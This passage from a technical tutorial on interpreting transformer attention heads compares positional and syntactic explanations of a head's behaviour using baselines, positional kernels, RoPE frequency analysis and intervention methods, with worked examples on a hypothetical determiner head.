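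$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|a_{ij}(x) - \bar{a}_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j* in sentence *x*, and $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is its average over all sentences. A head that attends by position alone has the same weights in every sentence and scores 0. Head 11 scored 0.004, the lowest in the model. It attends to the previous token almost regardless of the words. Its alignment score was high because English word order often puts syntactically related words next to each other. In this corpus, the previous token had a 42 percent chance of being in a dependency relation with the current one.

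Variability is useful because it needs no grammatical annotation, but a high score is not evidence that a head tracks grammar. Induction and duplicate-token heads also attend to different positions in different texts. The share of attention that a head gives to determiners is weak evidence too, because a head could attend to every "the" in a passage without connecting any of them to the current noun phrase. The five GPT-2 small heads that attended most to determiners were all in the first four layers, but this is therefore only weak evidence for claim B about an early head.

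A significance test doesn't remove the confound either, if it tests against the wrong alternative. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, wanted a single score for all kinds of head. For each word, they listed the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, and called this set a sieve. Their score compares the average attention to tokens in the sieve with the average attention to all tokens:

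$$\beta = \frac{\text{attention to the sieve} \,/\, \text{tokens in the sieve}}{\text{total attention} \,/\, \text{tokens in the input}}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. To be assigned a role, a head needed an average score above 3, confirmed by a one-tailed test on 1,000 inputs for each of four language tasks, because a few extreme sentences can inflate an average. One head had a high enough raw average for a role, but the test did not support it. The threshold is not very high, though. In a 30-token input, a sieve containing one grammatical partner reaches it with an attention weight of only 0.1.

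Pande and colleagues tested each role separately, so a head could have several. Across the four tasks, between 42.1 and 88.8 percent of BERT's syntactic heads were also local heads, which favour tokens within about two positions, with a mean of 70.9 percent. The syntactic and local scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Pande and colleagues attributed this overlap to the closeness of grammatically related words, as *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* had done. Their test compares a head's attention with evenly spread attention, and a previous-token head beats that baseline on any relation that usually holds between neighbours. A tiny p-value would therefore show that a head reliably attends to determiners, but not that it does so because they are determiners.

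### The best fixed offset and the cases it misses

A fairer comparison is with the best rule that uses distance alone. For each relation, we try every fixed offset, such as "always pick the word one back", and keep the one that is right most often. Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10 percent higher than this baseline. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small, in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, that earlier work had selected by this criterion for attending from verbs to their subjects. The best offset for that relation is one back, so each of these heads must find subjects more often than a pure previous-token head would.

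The 10 percent margin is ambiguous because it can mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline, and the choice sometimes matters. In Voita and colleagues' results, the best head for linking adverbs to verbs scored 52 percent against a baseline of 46 percent. That is a gain of 6 percentage points, or 13 percent of the baseline, so the head meets the margin only under the second reading. The margin is also impossible to reach when the baseline is already very high.

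We can get more out of the two numbers by working out what they imply about the cases that the baseline misses. Let *b* be the baseline's accuracy, which is also the share of cases where the partner stands at the best offset, and let *p* be the head's accuracy. Even if the head gets every one of those cases right, its other hits must come from the remaining 1 − *b*. Its accuracy at other distances is therefore at least

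$$\frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

The table applies this to some of Clark and colleagues' results for BERT on newspaper text. All figures are percentages.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset | Minimum accuracy at other distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("up" in "give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was sold") | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
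| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Preposition | 66.7 | 61.8 | 13 |
| Noun compound ("stock" in "stock market") | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |

The particle head beats its baseline by less than 8 points, so it fails the 10 percent test, yet it must be right in at least 90 percent of the cases where the particle does not directly follow its verb. The noun compound head's score of 70.4 percent gives almost no reason to think that it does more than pick the next word. But the same BERT head also scores best on adjectives and passive auxiliaries, and on passive auxiliaries it is right twice as often as the best offset. Someone who tested it only on noun compounds could easily conclude that it is positional.

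A claim that a head is syntactic should name the relation, because success on one relation is weak evidence of success on others. The best single head in Clark and colleagues' tests scored 34.5 percent across all relations, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, likewise found heads that beat the baselines on single relations, but none that recovered the structure of whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline.

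The formula gives only a minimum, so scoring the non-adjacent cases directly is better when we have the data. *Start Making Sense(s)* did this for two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M. Both attended from an ambiguous noun to the modifier directly before it, such as from "lamb" to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". Because the modifier was also the previous token, these phrases could not distinguish a head that attends to modifiers from one that attends to the previous token. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", while the other attended mainly to "of", the token just before the noun.

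We can test the example head on 1,000 words from natural text, each in a noun phrase that begins with a determiner. The determiner immediately precedes 700 of them, so the baseline scores 70 percent. The head attends most strongly to the determiner in 71 percent of cases, but this result is less impressive when we split the count.

| Strongest attention | Determiner one back (700 words) | Determiner further back (300 words) | All 1,000 words |
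|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on the previous word | 685 | 255 | 940 |
| Falls on the determiner | 685 | 25 | 710 |

When the two claims make the same prediction, the head's attention matches both. When they differ, it matches claim A 85 percent of the time and claim B 8 percent. On these words the head also meets the 90 percent threshold for a positional head, but it would have to do the same on text outside noun phrases to qualify as one. The same pattern appears in single phrases such as "these very old", where the head at "old" gives 0.79 of its attention to "very" and 0.09 to "these".

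We can use McNemar's test to check whether the head's 71 percent is significantly better than the baseline's 70. The test uses only the words on which the two differ. The head found the determiner 25 times when it was not one word back, and missed it 15 times when it was. If the head and the baseline were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time. A much larger sample might make the one-point gain significant, but claim B would still be wrong in most of the cases that matter.

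Searching many heads for a syntactic one also risks false positives. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) keeps the head with the highest recall for each relation, which is common practice. In a model with 144 heads, about seven will pass a test at the 0.05 level by chance even if none has the property. It is safer to choose both the head and the best offset on one set of sentences and report the head's score on another. The example head avoids much of this problem because we chose it for its effect on the model's output, before looking at its attention.

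### Attention weight and contribution

Attention weights are a poor guide to how much a head takes from each token, because the vectors that come out of its output-value matrix differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that actually enters the sum:

$$\text{contribution}_{ij} = \left\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \right\rVert$$

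Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the first token, whose vector has length 0.2, and 0.30 on the previous token, whose vector has length 2.0. Multiplying attention by length gives contributions of 0.12 and 0.60. The previous token gets half as much attention as the first token but contributes five times as much.

In BERT, the standard deviation of these vector lengths, before weighting, was on average 22 percent of the mean within a head. In the head where they varied most, the longest vector was about thirteen times the shortest. For the separator token that BERT uses as a sink, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69). More common words also tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation 0.75 between rarity and length). Determiners are among the most common words in English, so a weight of 0.81 on "these" may well overstate how much that word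 contributes to the head's output. However, these are averages over all of BERT's heads, and a head that specialises in determiners could be an exception.

Length still ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel and leave nothing in the output. Ferrando and Voita therefore measure how close each vector is to the total:

$$\text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)}$$

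Here $z_j$ is one of the vectors being added, $y$ is their sum, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the vectors are (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is (0, 1), and the third vector gets all the importance although it is the shortest. In their method, the sum includes the residual stream and the outputs of the layer's other heads. One drawback is that a vector that mostly subtracts from the stream scores zero, even if its function is to remove information.

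Contribution scores measure what a head adds to the residual stream more accurately than attention weights do, but they can obscure where the head attends. In "these very old", the example head puts 0.79 of its attention on "very" and 0.09 on "these". If its vector for "very" had length 0.2 and its vector for "these" had length 2.0, the contributions would be 0.16 and 0.18. Judged by contribution, the head would seem to favour the determiner, although it gives "very" nearly nine times as much attention. Such a head would attend by position but carry mainly the information that determiners express. Claims A and B concern attention, so the attention weights (without sinks) are the right measure for them, and contributions belong in a separate column. The weights still combine the effects of position and content, which only an analysis of the query-key matrix can separate.

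Neither measure shows whether the model uses what the head adds. Timkey and Linzen forced their four subject-verb heads to attend only to the wrong noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". They then scored the model's choice between a continuation that suits the flower ("blooming") and one that suits the bed ("made"). A score of 1 means that the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means that it behaves as if the bed were. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still clearly treated the flower as the subject. This effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads, but the difference was reliable on a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network.

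## Separating position from content in the weights

The example head may attend more to "very" than to "these" at "old" in "these very old" because "very" is closer, or because the head gives more weight to words like "very" than to words like "these", regardless of position. We can often separate the two effects by looking at the matrices that produce the attention weights, which makes the result depend less on which sentences we tested. How clean the separation is depends on how the model encodes position and on the head's layer.

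### Position vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token vector before layer 0. Without layer normalisation, a layer-0 head's attention scores would split exactly into a token part and a position part. Layer normalisation rescales each summed vector to a standard length before it reaches the head. The original length depends on both the token and the position, so the rescaling mixes them.

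Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found an approximation that separates them again. To score a source position *j* from the current position *i*, a head multiplies a query vector from *i* by a key vector from *j*. The key is

$$k_j = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{(e_j + p_j)W_K}{\lVert e_j + p_j\rVert} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sqrt{d}\,\frac{(e_j + p_i)W_K}{\lVert e_j + p_i\rVert}}_{E_j} + \underbrace{\sqrt{d}\,\frac{(p_j - p_i)W_K}{\sqrt{\lVert p_j\rVert^2 + C^2}}}_{P_j}$$

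Here $e_j$ is the token vector, $p_j$ is the position vector, $d$ is the width of the residual stream, $W_K$ is the head's key matrix and $C$ is a typical length for a token vector. The token term $E_j$ treats every token as if it were at the current position. The position term $P_j$ adds the difference between the token's real position and the current one.

The position term also makes the crude assumption that every token vector has the same length. At a fixed position, the true combined length varies by about 20 percent in either direction from token to token. But nearby positions have similar vectors, so $p_j - p_i$ is small and the error has little effect. The approximation is therefore most accurate for nearby tokens, and most layer-0 heads in GPT-2 small put most of their attention on the previous 50 tokens.

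The exponential in the softmax turns the sum of the two terms into a product. With $q_i$ as the query and $d_h$ as the head's width, we can define

$$\text{kernel}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot P_m/\sqrt{d_h}}}, \qquad \text{content}_{ij} = e^{\,q_i \cdot E_j/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

and write the attention weight as

$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{\text{kernel}_{ij}\times\text{content}_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i}\text{kernel}_{im}\times\text{content}_{im}}$$

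The positional kernel is the attention that the head would give each position if all the tokens were identical. The content factor raises or lowers that amount according to the token. Only the ratios between content factors matter, because the division cancels any multiplier shared by all of them. We can therefore give an ordinary token a factor of 1 and express the others relative to it.

Gibson checked the approximation on 100 web texts by measuring the share of attention it puts in the wrong place, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between true and approximate weights. The error was typically about 5 percent, but this figure covers six heads that spread their attention widely. A previous-token head depends on sharp differences between adjacent positions, so the error is worth measuring again for any such head.

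An online post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, applies the same method to all twelve layer-0 heads of GPT-2 small and finds three kernel shapes. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have a local kernel, which concentrates on about the last five tokens. Seven others have a kernel that decays slowly with distance, and heads 5 and 11 attend almost evenly to the whole text. The shapes barely change with the current token, and the local ones shift with the current position, so it is reasonable to describe a head's kernel without specifying a token or position.

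The kernel can also distinguish heads with the same label. Earlier work had classified heads 1, 5 and 10 as duplicate-token heads, but their kernels show that heads 1 and 10 attend more to nearby copies, while head 5 attends about equally to copies at any distance.

The same post summarises the width of a kernel as an effective token count, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared kernel values. A kernel spread evenly over *m* tokens has a count of *m*. The count makes it easy to compare all the heads in a model, but it doesn't show where the attention goes. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token both have a count of 1.

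### Token-to-token scores

The kernel settles only half of the question. To find out which tokens a head prefers, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, expanded the layer-0 scores of GPT-2 into six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^{\top} + b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

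Here $W$ is the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$, $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the scaling factors from layer normalisation. The three terms with $e_j$ depend on the source token, so they correspond to the content factor, and the three with $p_j$ depend on the source position, so they correspond to the kernel.

Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured how much the head's attention changed. The two terms that pair a token with a position mattered less than the other four. That helps explain why the kernels look much the same whatever the current token is, since the current token can change which positions the head favours only through $e_i W p_j^{\top}$.

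The position terms favour nearby tokens. The term $b\,p_j^{\top}$ rises steadily through the text, so the latest tokens the head can see score highest. The term $p_i W p_j^{\top}$ oscillates but also tends to be high near the current position. After the softmax, the oscillation almost disappears and attention falls mainly on the last few tokens. This prediction from position alone closely resembled the average attention on real text for head 7, but not for head 1, because the token-to-token term dominates there.

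That term, $e_i W e_j^{\top}$, gives a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text. For example, if we fix the current token as "iens", we can rank all 50,257 possible source tokens by score. In head 7, the top two are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". With " Jackson" as the current token, the same head ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest.

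To test this beyond chosen examples, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side in a large collection of web pages. They measured the match by AUROC (the AUC used above for backup heads). Chance level is 0.5, and higher values mean that tokens found before the current one in real text tend to outrank random tokens. The table lists their averages alongside the kernel shapes.

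| Kernel shape | Layer-0 heads of GPT-2 small, with AUROC for adjacent pairs |
|---|---|
| Local | 7 (0.88), 4 (0.69), 3 (0.63) |
| Slow decay | 6 (0.79), 0 (0.73), 10 (0.62), 2 (0.55), 8 (0.44), 1 (0.40), 9 (0.40) |
| Nearly even | 11 (0.81), 5 (0.29) |

Only head 7 combines a local kernel with a high AUROC, so it is the best candidate for a subword-merging head. Head 11 has the second-highest AUROC, but its kernel spreads attention over the whole text, so it would also attend to " sap" when it appears hundreds of tokens before "iens". A match with adjacent pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that a head joins neighbouring tokens. The low scores of heads 1 and 5 fit their duplicate-token label, since a word seldom follows a copy of itself.

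Token-to-token scores are weak evidence for claim B unless we control for how common each pair of words is. If the example head were in layer 0, we could fix "old" as the current token and check whether "the", "these" and "those" scored near the top. But "the old" is a common pair, so a head that gives high scores to common pairs would produce the same ranking. A fair test would compare the determiners with other words that precede "old" equally often.

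Word frequency is another confound. The term $b\,e_j^{\top}$ gives each source token a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the current token is. In head 7, this term had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract more attention. Gibson found that heads 0, 6 and 8 emphasise very common words such as "the" and "of" to varying degrees. Before calling a head a determiner head, we should check that "of" and "and" don't get the same boost as "the".

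In GPT-2, kernels are best computed away from both ends of the context window. The entries of the first token's position vector vary far more than those of the other position vectors, so layer normalisation divides that token's score by a much larger number. If the scores are negative, this moves the first token's score closer to zero and above the rest, which is one way an attention sink can form. The position vector for the last position, the 1,024th, seems undertrained, and the position scores there are almost flat.

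This method has limits even in layer 0. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't add constants to their queries, so the two terms with $b$ don't exist in those models. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that subword merging has to be selective, because a word that is already a single token needs no merging. Their analysis doesn't explain how the model turns off local attention for such words.

### The example head, and why later layers are harder

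In layer 0, the attention score between two positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions, not on the words in between. A layer-0 head can favour determiners, nearby tokens or both, but its score between "old" and "these" cannot depend on whether the noun phrase that "these" opened has ended. This limits what anyone can claim about a layer-0 head, whatever its attention looks like on ordinary text.

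Our example head is in layer 1, where position and content are harder to separate. The layer-0 heads have already copied information between positions, so the state at "very" may include something about "these". The layer-0 MLP has also combined token and position information, so the state is no longer a simple sum of the two. Position can take new forms too, and *positional kernels of attention heads* gives the example of a model that tracks which sentence of the text it is in. That paper therefore treats kernels as exact for layer 0 (apart from layer normalisation) but only as a rule of thumb for later layers.

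We can still estimate a kernel there. The post averages a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. If the average content is the same at every position, any difference between the averages must come from position, and the softmax of their scores gives the kernel. The assumption fails at the start of a text, where many later heads attend by default, so the post leaves out the first few positions.

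Suppose we do this for the example head in a model with learned positions. The estimated kernel is 0.08 for the token two back, 0.80 for the token one back and 0.12 for the current token, with almost nothing elsewhere. Its effective token count is 1 / (0.08² + 0.80² + 0.12²), or about 1.5. Determiners have an average content factor of 1.1 and other words have a factor of 1. At "old" in "these old", the determiner is one back, so its weight should be

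$$\frac{0.80 \times 1.1}{0.08 + 0.80 \times 1.1 + 0.12} = \frac{0.88}{1.08} = 0.81$$

In "these very old", the determiner is two back:

$$a_{\text{these}} = \frac{0.08 \times 1.1}{0.08 \times 1.1 + 0.80 + 0.12} = \frac{0.088}{1.008} = 0.09, \qquad a_{\text{very}} = \frac{0.80}{1.008} = 0.79$$

These match the weights we measured earlier. The agreement is informative because the kernel came from averages over other texts, not from these two phrases. The head has a slight preference for determiners, but this preference has little effect on where the head attends.

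To see how far the head is from claim B, we can ask how strong the preference would have to be. A determiner *k* tokens back gets more attention than the previous word only if

$$\frac{\text{content}_{\text{determiner}}}{\text{content}_{\text{previous word}}} > \frac{\text{kernel one back}}{\text{kernel } k \text{ back}}$$

For a determiner two positions back, the right-hand side is 0.80 / 0.08, so the factor would have to be above 10, and above 11.5 for the determiner to get more than half of all the attention. Determiners now gain ln 1.1, or about 0.10, in the scores that go into the softmax, and would need to gain ln 10, or about 2.3, which is 24 times as much.

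If a head had a wider kernel that halved with each step back, and a stronger preference that favoured determiners by a factor of 30, a determiner up to five tokens back would get more attention than the previous word. This head would find the nearest determiner in most noun phrases and would match claim B very well on ordinary text. It would still use only distance and word class, so at "open" in "these keys open" it would attend to "these" even though the noun phrase had ended. It would be specialised under the definitions above, because describing it requires a linguistic category, but "nearest determiner" would be a more accurate label than "determiner of the current noun phrase".

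Averaging the content factor over contexts could hide variation in a layer-1 head. For example, the factor for "very" might be higher after "these" than after "is" if a layer-0 head had already marked "very" as part of a plural noun phrase. Computing the factor separately for each context would reveal this. If the factor did vary, the layer-1 head might be attending to "very" partly for information that came from "these", but only an intervention on the layer-0 head could show whether it was.

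### Distance penalties and rotary encoding

Some models adjust attention scores for distance instead of adding position vectors. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a rate the designers fix for each head. T5 adds a learned bonus or penalty for each distance. Gibson notes that both schemes are easier to analyse than GPT-2 because the position term is already separate and layer normalisation doesn't affect it. The kernel is the softmax of the position terms. If an ALiBi head's penalty grows by 0.5 per token, each step back divides its kernel by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

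An ALiBi kernel always peaks at the current token, where the penalty is zero, so the penalty alone can't make a previous-token head. Something in the content has to move the head's attention off the current token. A high content factor therefore isn't evidence against a positional rule in ALiBi models.

RoPE is harder because position and content don't form separate terms. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write the score as a sum over the pairs, which we can express as

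$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{d_h/2} \lVert q_i^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_j^{(m)}\rVert \cos\!\big(\phi_m + (j-i)\,g_m\big), \qquad g_m = \theta^{-2(m-1)/d_h}$$

Here $\phi_m$ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation, and it depends on what the two positions contain. The frequency $g_m$ is the angle the pair turns per token. The fastest pair turns one radian (57 degrees) per token. With the usual base θ of 10,000, the slowest turns about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so it turns only about 6 degrees over 1,000 tokens.

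Fast pairs are therefore useful for detecting exact distances, while slow pairs can match two tokens' content almost regardless of distance. Newer models often slow the slow pairs further by using a larger base: Llama 3 uses 500,000, and *WavePrune* (2026) gives one million for Qwen3.

Because the content angle and the distance are inside the same cosine, the kernel can differ from one token to another. Gibson describes a possible head that attends more to one token than another at even positions and less at odd ones, and a preliminary look at the Pythia models didn't rule out something like this. But *positional kernels of attention heads* reports that the kernel often depends only weakly on the source token. The safest approach is to calculate a separate curve of score against distance for each pair of tokens. In layer 0 this requires only the weights, and for claims A and B we could compare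 the curves from "old" to "these" and from "old" to "very".

### Heads that use the fast rotations

A RoPE head can attend to the previous token whatever the tokens are. Barbero and colleagues show this with a simple construction. Every position has the same query, and every key is that query rotated by one step. RoPE then aligns the previous token's key exactly with the current query, while keys at other distances point in other directions.

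The score is the squared length of the query times $\cos((i-j-1)g)$. Suppose the squared length is 10 and the head uses only the fastest pair, which turns one radian per token. The previous token then scores 10, while the current token and the token two back each score 10 × cos(1), or 5.4. After the softmax, each of those two gets about 1 percent of the previous token's weight. But the token seven back is six radians from the previous token, almost a full turn, so it scores 9.6 and gets 67 percent of the previous token's weight. Using a few more fast pairs fixes this. For instance, a pair that turns 0.75 radians per token contributes a factor of cos(4.5), or −0.21, for the token seven back.

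A head without any position encoding can't act as a previous-token head. Suppose a text consists of a start token followed by the same word twice. At the second copy, both copies have identical keys, so the head must give them equal weight, and neither can get more than half. A previous-token head must be able to put nearly all of its attention on the first copy. This proof applies to a head acting directly on the token vectors, as in layer 0. Later heads can recover some information about order, because each position in a left-to-right model can attend to a different number of earlier tokens.

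Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble their construction. They measured the average length of each query and key pair on ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs were much longer in most heads, but heads 5 and 8 in layer 0 stood out for using the fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. They found the same general preference for slow pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

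The length of a pair sets only an upper limit on how much it can affect the score, since two long vectors at right angles contribute nothing. A head with long, fast pairs is therefore a candidate for a positional head, and we still need to calculate how its scores vary with distance to confirm that it is one.

An indexing mistake can spoil this analysis. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) warns that many models pair dimension *j* with dimension *j* + *d*<sub>h</sub>/2 rather than with its neighbour. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair is dimensions 0 and 64, and the slowest is 63 and 127. Someone who took the first 64 dimensions as the fast ones would therefore select one dimension from every pair, fast or slow. The Pythia models also rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the rest get no position information from RoPE.

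Heads can also use fast and slow pairs together. Barbero and colleagues describe a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start of the text. The fast pairs seem to detect the distance, while a band of slow pairs probably directs the attention to the start token. A determiner head could likewise attend one token back only if that token is a determiner. At "old" in "these very old", it would attend to neither "very" nor "these". The example head gives "very" 0.79 of its attention, so it isn't this type, but tests on phrases like "these old" alone could not have shown that.

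Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, propose a test that works with any position encoding. They keep the query fixed and swap the keys of earlier tokens. If the attention scores stay with the positions, the head is acting positionally, and if they move with the tokens, it is acting symbolically. They also prove that the variance of the scores can't exceed the average squared change in a position's score plus the average squared change in a token's score. A head can therefore be both fully positional and fully symbolic only if it scores all the earlier tokens equally.

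For the example head, we can swap the keys of "these" and "very" in "these very old". The weight one position back changes only from 0.79 to 0.81, and the weight two positions back from 0.09 to 0.07, so the attention stays with the position. If the head tracked determiners, the weight on "these" would move with it.

Urrutia and colleagues applied scores based on this idea to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. Symbolic heads mostly used low frequencies, as Barbero and colleagues had suggested. Positional heads used moderately high frequencies, but heads with nearly even attention used the highest. This seems to conflict with the previous-token head in Gemma 7B, which relies on the highest-frequency pairs. The difference may come from the measure, which averages attention over blocks of tokens in a long prompt and so could miss a preference for exactly one token back.

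### A weight signature that changes between model families

Calculating kernels and distance curves for every head takes some work, so a single number from the weights would be convenient. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested one based on the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix. A real eigenvalue corresponds to a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips, while a pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which it also rotates. Li measured the share of rotation as

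$$D = \frac{\sum_r \lvert \mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r\rvert}{\sum_r \lvert\lambda_r\rvert}$$

where $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues and Im takes the imaginary part. A matrix that only stretches vectors scores 0, and one that turns every vector by 90 degrees within a plane scores 1. Li then found the five heads in each of seven models that attended most strongly to the previous token, and ranked their scores against all the heads in the same model.

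| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of *D*, five strongest previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, a quarter of dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE, all dimensions | 79 |

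Previous-token heads look rotational in the RoPE models. In the other models, their matrices look more like those of heads that match content. This makes sense given how each model encodes position. With learned positions, a head can find the previous token by matching similar position vectors. This gives the next token the same score, but the head can't attend to the next token anyway, so its matrix doesn't need to distinguish before from after. Under RoPE, the head has to use rotations. ALiBi applies its distance penalty outside the query-key matrix.

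A low rotation score would therefore be mild evidence against claim A in Llama and no evidence against it in GPT-2. The score can mislead even within GPT-2, because it correlates positively (0.29) with attention to the previous token across all 144 heads, yet the strongest previous-token heads have scores in the bottom quarter.

A head can score high without having learned a rotation. Li found that a random matrix scores about 0.61, roughly the same as the previous-token heads in the RoPE models. Those heads stand out because training has lowered the scores of most other heads to about 0.40–0.45. An untrained head would score about as high, so a head's percentile within its model is more useful than its raw score.

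To test whether the rotation matters, Li removed the part of the RoPE score that distinguishes before from after. The cosine for each pair of dimensions can be written as

$$\cos(\phi + (j-i)g) = \cos\phi\,\cos((j-i)g) - \sin\phi\,\sin((j-i)g)$$

Swapping a distance of one token back for one token forward changes only the sine part. Phase ablation sets this part to zero. In Barbero and colleagues' construction with the fastest pair, the cosines for the current token, one back and two back are 0.54, 1 and 0.54. Phase ablation changes these values to 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the head now attends most to the current token.

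Li applied this to every head in the three RoPE models, one at a time, and measured the loss on repeated sequences of random tokens, which models predict with induction heads. In each model, the ablation that raised the loss most was on one of the two strongest previous-token heads. It raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. Li claims in the abstract that this eliminates induction, but that overstates the result for the two larger models. Even a loss of 1.11 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.33 for the right token, far above chance.

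For between 92 and 99 percent of heads, the ablation changed the loss by less than 0.01. These included most of the other strong previous-token heads, perhaps because several heads do the same job. As with other ablations, a head may therefore be positional even if the effect is negligible.

The contrast between model families also rests on only seven models. The four without RoPE all rank below the three with it, which would happen by chance one time in 35 (*p* = 0.029). With seven models divided this way, *p* cannot be lower, however many heads each model has. Only one of the seven uses ALiBi, two of the three RoPE models are from the Pythia family, and the third, Llama, is the only one that rotates all its dimensions.

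Li also trained small two-layer models with penalties on particular parts of the query-key matrix, using five random seeds for each setting. When the penalty suppressed the sine part in RoPE models, induction took about 1.4 times as long to appear but reached the same final performance. The previous-token head still formed, using only the cosine part. Rotation is the usual but not the only way for a RoPE model to build such a head, so a head without the signature may still attend one token back. Checking the head's scores at each distance is a more direct way to test whether it does.

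## Intervening on where a head attends, what it carries and what reads it

The example head's attention and weights both suggest that it attends one token back. Neither shows whether the model's preference for "keys" depends on that pattern, what the head carries from "these", or which later parts of the model use that information. To find out, we can run the model and change only where the head attends, only what it carries, or only what a particular later part reads from it.

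### Replacing the attention pattern

To test whether position is enough, we replace the head's attention with an average that depends only on distance. We run the model on many texts and record the mean weight the head gives to the token *k* positions back:

$$\bar{a}(k) = \text{mean of } a_{i,\,i-k} \text{ over all texts and positions } i$$

We then run the model on "these old" and use these weights in place of the head's own:

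$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_{k} \bar{a}(k)\; x_{i-k}\, W_{OV}}{\sum_{k} \bar{a}(k)}$$

The value vectors $x_{i-k} W_{OV}$ still come from the current text. The division makes the weights sum to one near the start of a text, where some distances don't exist. If the behaviour survives, the head can attend to the right place without using information about what the tokens are.

We need a floor to compare the result with, and mean ablation provides one:

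$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{avg}} - G_{\text{mean}}}{G - G_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here *G* is the original preference, $G_{\text{mean}}$ is the preference after mean ablation and $G_{\text{avg}}$ is the preference with average attention. For the example head, mean ablation lowers the preference from 3.0 to 1.2, and average attention brings it back to 2.9, so the recovery is 1.7 / 1.8, or 94 percent. The average weight one token back is 0.77, compared with the 0.81 that the head gives "these" on this prompt. If the head's effect is proportional to its weight on "these", we would expect a preference of 1.2 + 1.8 × 0.77 / 0.81, which also rounds to 2.9.

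The result depends heavily on which texts are used for the average. Suppose a true determiner head puts 0.81 of its attention on the determiner at any distance. In the 1,000 words we tested earlier, the determiner was one position back 70 percent of the time, so this head's average weight one position back would be 0.57. Using that average on "these old" would recover about 70 percent of the effect, even though the head's rule doesn't depend on distance. Averaging over text outside noun phrases avoids this, because that text has no determiners for the head to attend to. The example head's figure of 0.77 comes from such text.

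When the first token is an attention sink, it is better to give it its own average weight. It is at a different distance from every position, so averaging by distance would spread the attention it receives over many unrelated tokens. A simple control is to shift the whole pattern one token further back. For the example head, this moves most of the attention off "these", so the preference should fall to about 1.2. If the preference stays high, something other than the head's attention to "these" restored it.

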